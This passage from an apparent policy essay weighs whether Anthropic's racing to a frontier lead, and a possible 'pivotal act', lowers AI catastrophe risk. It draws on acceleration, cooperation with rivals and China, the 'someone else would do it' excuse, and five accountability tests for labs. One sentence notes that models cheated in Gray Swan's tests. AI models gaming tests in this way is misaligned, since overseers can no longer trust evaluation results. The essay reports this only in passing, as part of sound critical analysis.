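All this happened before Anthropic existed, so in the model it belongs in r_0, not in a. It is more useful as a test of the idea that a careful group should get ahead and then use its lead for safety, because it shows that the people who build a lead may not be the ones who decide how to use it. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, and within a year the people who had argued for this plan had left OpenAI, which kept the technology and the lead.

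### The case that Anthropic was worth it

CA23 thinks that after racing ahead and spending its lead on safety research, Anthropic would complete the self-improvement process and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. CA23 rejects this strategy but gives six arguments in its favour:

- Making humanity safe from extinction is very hard, and this is one of the few complete plans for doing it.
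- If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best available.
- People today are not especially moral, which might justify Anthropic's gaining power.
- Anthropic's models are less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The argument about competitors' practices is the most convincing, because it concerns something that Anthropic has probably already done and that raises t directly. The policy argument is also somewhat convincing, though that depends on what the company asks for.

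The claim about ordinary misalignment needs better support, since the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests was one of OpenAI's. Anthropic was founded partly because of the danger of misalignment, so it is odd for the company to rely on the argument that assumes misalignment is negligible. The argument about morality would justify any group in leading if it thought itself better than everyone else, which is why so many of Anthropic's critics worry about the company's power.

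CA23 also expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. That would be a serious problem for the plan, because the lead is largely meant to provide time for extra safety work. If Anthropic reached the most dangerous stage only three weeks ahead, the risk might be little lower than if a rival led. In the model, r_L would move closer to r_0, and even modest acceleration would outweigh the benefit.

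Anthropic argues its own case in a section of its August 2026 risk report on the benefits of its operating as a frontier AI company. It has also included a section on "acceleration dynamics" in a risk report, so it accepts that a lab should consider this effect in assessing its own risk. But the company is poorly placed to judge whether the world needs it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report and did not. Next time, the Trust could ask someone to review the section on benefits, with ranges for the months of acceleration and for the standards that rivals adopted.

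The same report discloses an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may have kept it private partly to avoid accelerating others. That could work, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use and won't lose customers to it. But the model can still speed up Anthropic's own research, so withholding it reduces only some of the acceleration.

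### Making cooperation harder

Zarkesh is more worried about the effect on cooperation. He thinks Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and of China have hampered it both nationally and internationally. If a lab needs to distrust its rivals to justify its own speed, as he describes, it would be reluctant to sign an agreement that relies on trusting them.

The model can include Anthropic's effect on cooperation in a. If Anthropic's speed adds 1.5 points of risk and its effect on cooperation adds another point, a is 2.5 and the total risk rises to 10.5 percent. If Anthropic instead makes an agreement more likely, that lowers a and could offset much of the risk from its speed.

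A lab's effect on the chance of an international agreement may matter more than its effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require such an agreement. If he is right, a lab that brought dangerous AI forward by three months but helped to secure an agreement would have done much more good than harm.

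The evidence is mixed. In his September essay, Amodei called for coordination with China, though he also wanted to keep export controls. In his November essay, he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents. Anthropic also responded to OpenAI's disclosure of its training losses with a disclosure of its own. These acts suggest that Anthropic is willing to cooperate. But it still argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a Chinese official could reasonably wonder what China would gain from slowing down on those terms.

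### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Labs accused of speeding up AI development often reply that somebody else would have built the technology at about the same time. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says that an equally able person would otherwise take the job.

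Glover accepted that if the outcome would be the same either way, its badness gives the scientist no reason to refuse. But he warned that this excuse leaves out the side effects an act can have, including its influence on what other people do.

The excuse works best when there is one job, a replacement is ready to start at once and would do it equally well, and refusing would not change anyone else's mind. An engineer deciding whether to join a large lab may be in roughly that position, although a very talented one may not be.

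Glover's scientist takes an existing job, but Anthropic's founders started a new company. OpenAI did not close when they left, so the world gained another frontier lab. Anyone who claims this made no difference has to show that the same people and money would have produced as much progress elsewhere. Some of that progress would probably have happened anyway, because OpenAI and Google would have hired many of Anthropic's researchers, but probably not all of it, because investors would not have given OpenAI all the money they put into Anthropic.

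If someone else would have built the same model two years later, the firm that built it first is still responsible for its arriving two years sooner. Hao argues that neither Google nor the large Chinese companies were prepared to spend huge sums on scaling language models until they saw from ChatGPT that it would pay. So in 2019, the claim that "someone else would do it" was probably wrong by a few years. It is much closer to the truth in 2026, partly because the people who believed it built the models that persuaded other companies to invest.

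A lab also has to make the same assumptions about its influence when it counts the harms of its presence as when it counts the benefits. If Anthropic is so replaceable that its absence would not have slowed anyone down, others would probably have done much of its safety research too. Similarly, if rivals copy its standards, they probably also react to its new models. Amodei avoids this inconsistency because he acknowledges both effects.

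The argument gets much weaker when every firm uses it. Suppose four labs are building a technology that carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If any one of them stopped, the other three would carry on and the risk would fall only to 9.9 percent. Each lab could truthfully say that it adds 0.1 points. Those contributions add up to only 0.4 points, but if all four labs stopped, the risk would fall by the full 10 points. Derek Parfit argued more generally in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

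Anthropic's August report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that other developers' models exist. Mowshowitz approves of covering both. A lab that reported only the marginal risk would be using the replaceability argument without stating it.

Amodei knows who the other builders are and can call them, whereas Glover's scientist probably doesn't know who else has applied for the job. If each lab is building only because the others are, each has a good reason to find out whether the others would stop too. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Sam Altman to talk to each other directly instead of through essays and social media. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

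### Are the five tests too strict?

A lab could fairly object that no competing firm could pass all five tests. Some of the tests conflict, since a lab whose rivals adopt all its standards will lose its safety margin over them. And no company that sells only frontier AI can make its income independent of frontier AI. If every lab must fail, the tests might seem useless for deciding which one to trust.

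If a lab can't show that its presence lowers the total risk, it doesn't have to close, but outsiders don't have enough reason to believe that its leadership makes them safer. Regulators don't accept weaker evidence for a drug just because trials are expensive and the manufacturer has competitors. An AI lab is asking for more than permission to sell a drug. It wants people to accept a possible catastrophe because they trust its character.

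The complaint is still right about some of the conditions, so outsiders should separate those a firm could meet immediately from those it can't meet without help.

| Condition | What a firm can do alone | What needs rivals or law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Submit every model to independent tests and allow publication | Rivals taking the same tests |
| Standards that rivals adopt | Publish its safety methods and let others use them free | Rivals adopting the costly ones |
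| Income | Limit long-term spending commitments and keep enough cash to survive a halt | A joint pause in which customers have nowhere better to go |
| Exit | Name a precise trigger and an outside judge | A halt long enough to fix a hard problem |
| External verification | Guarantee access, interviews and publication in writing | Power to inspect a lab that refuses |

A firm deserves more blame for failing in the middle column than in the last one. External verification takes some staff time and carries some risk to secrets, but it doesn't require a lab to fall behind. Writing down a precise exit trigger puts almost no burden on a lab until the trigger is met, and a lab that fears stopping alone can make the trigger depend on what its rivals do.

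Amodei divides his own plan in much the same way. Anthropic committed by itself to embedded evaluators, but he wants governments and industry to set the pace of development together. This division is reasonable as long as a lab doesn't use the measures that need other people as an excuse for neglecting what it can do alone.

A lab that says competition makes the conditions impossible weakens its own case for leading. The race to the top works only if a firm can stay responsible while it competes and competition rewards it for doing so. If competition instead punishes any firm that accepts inspection or promises to stop, putting a responsible firm in the lead won't solve the problem, and the firm should be asking for a law that imposes those conditions on everyone, itself included.
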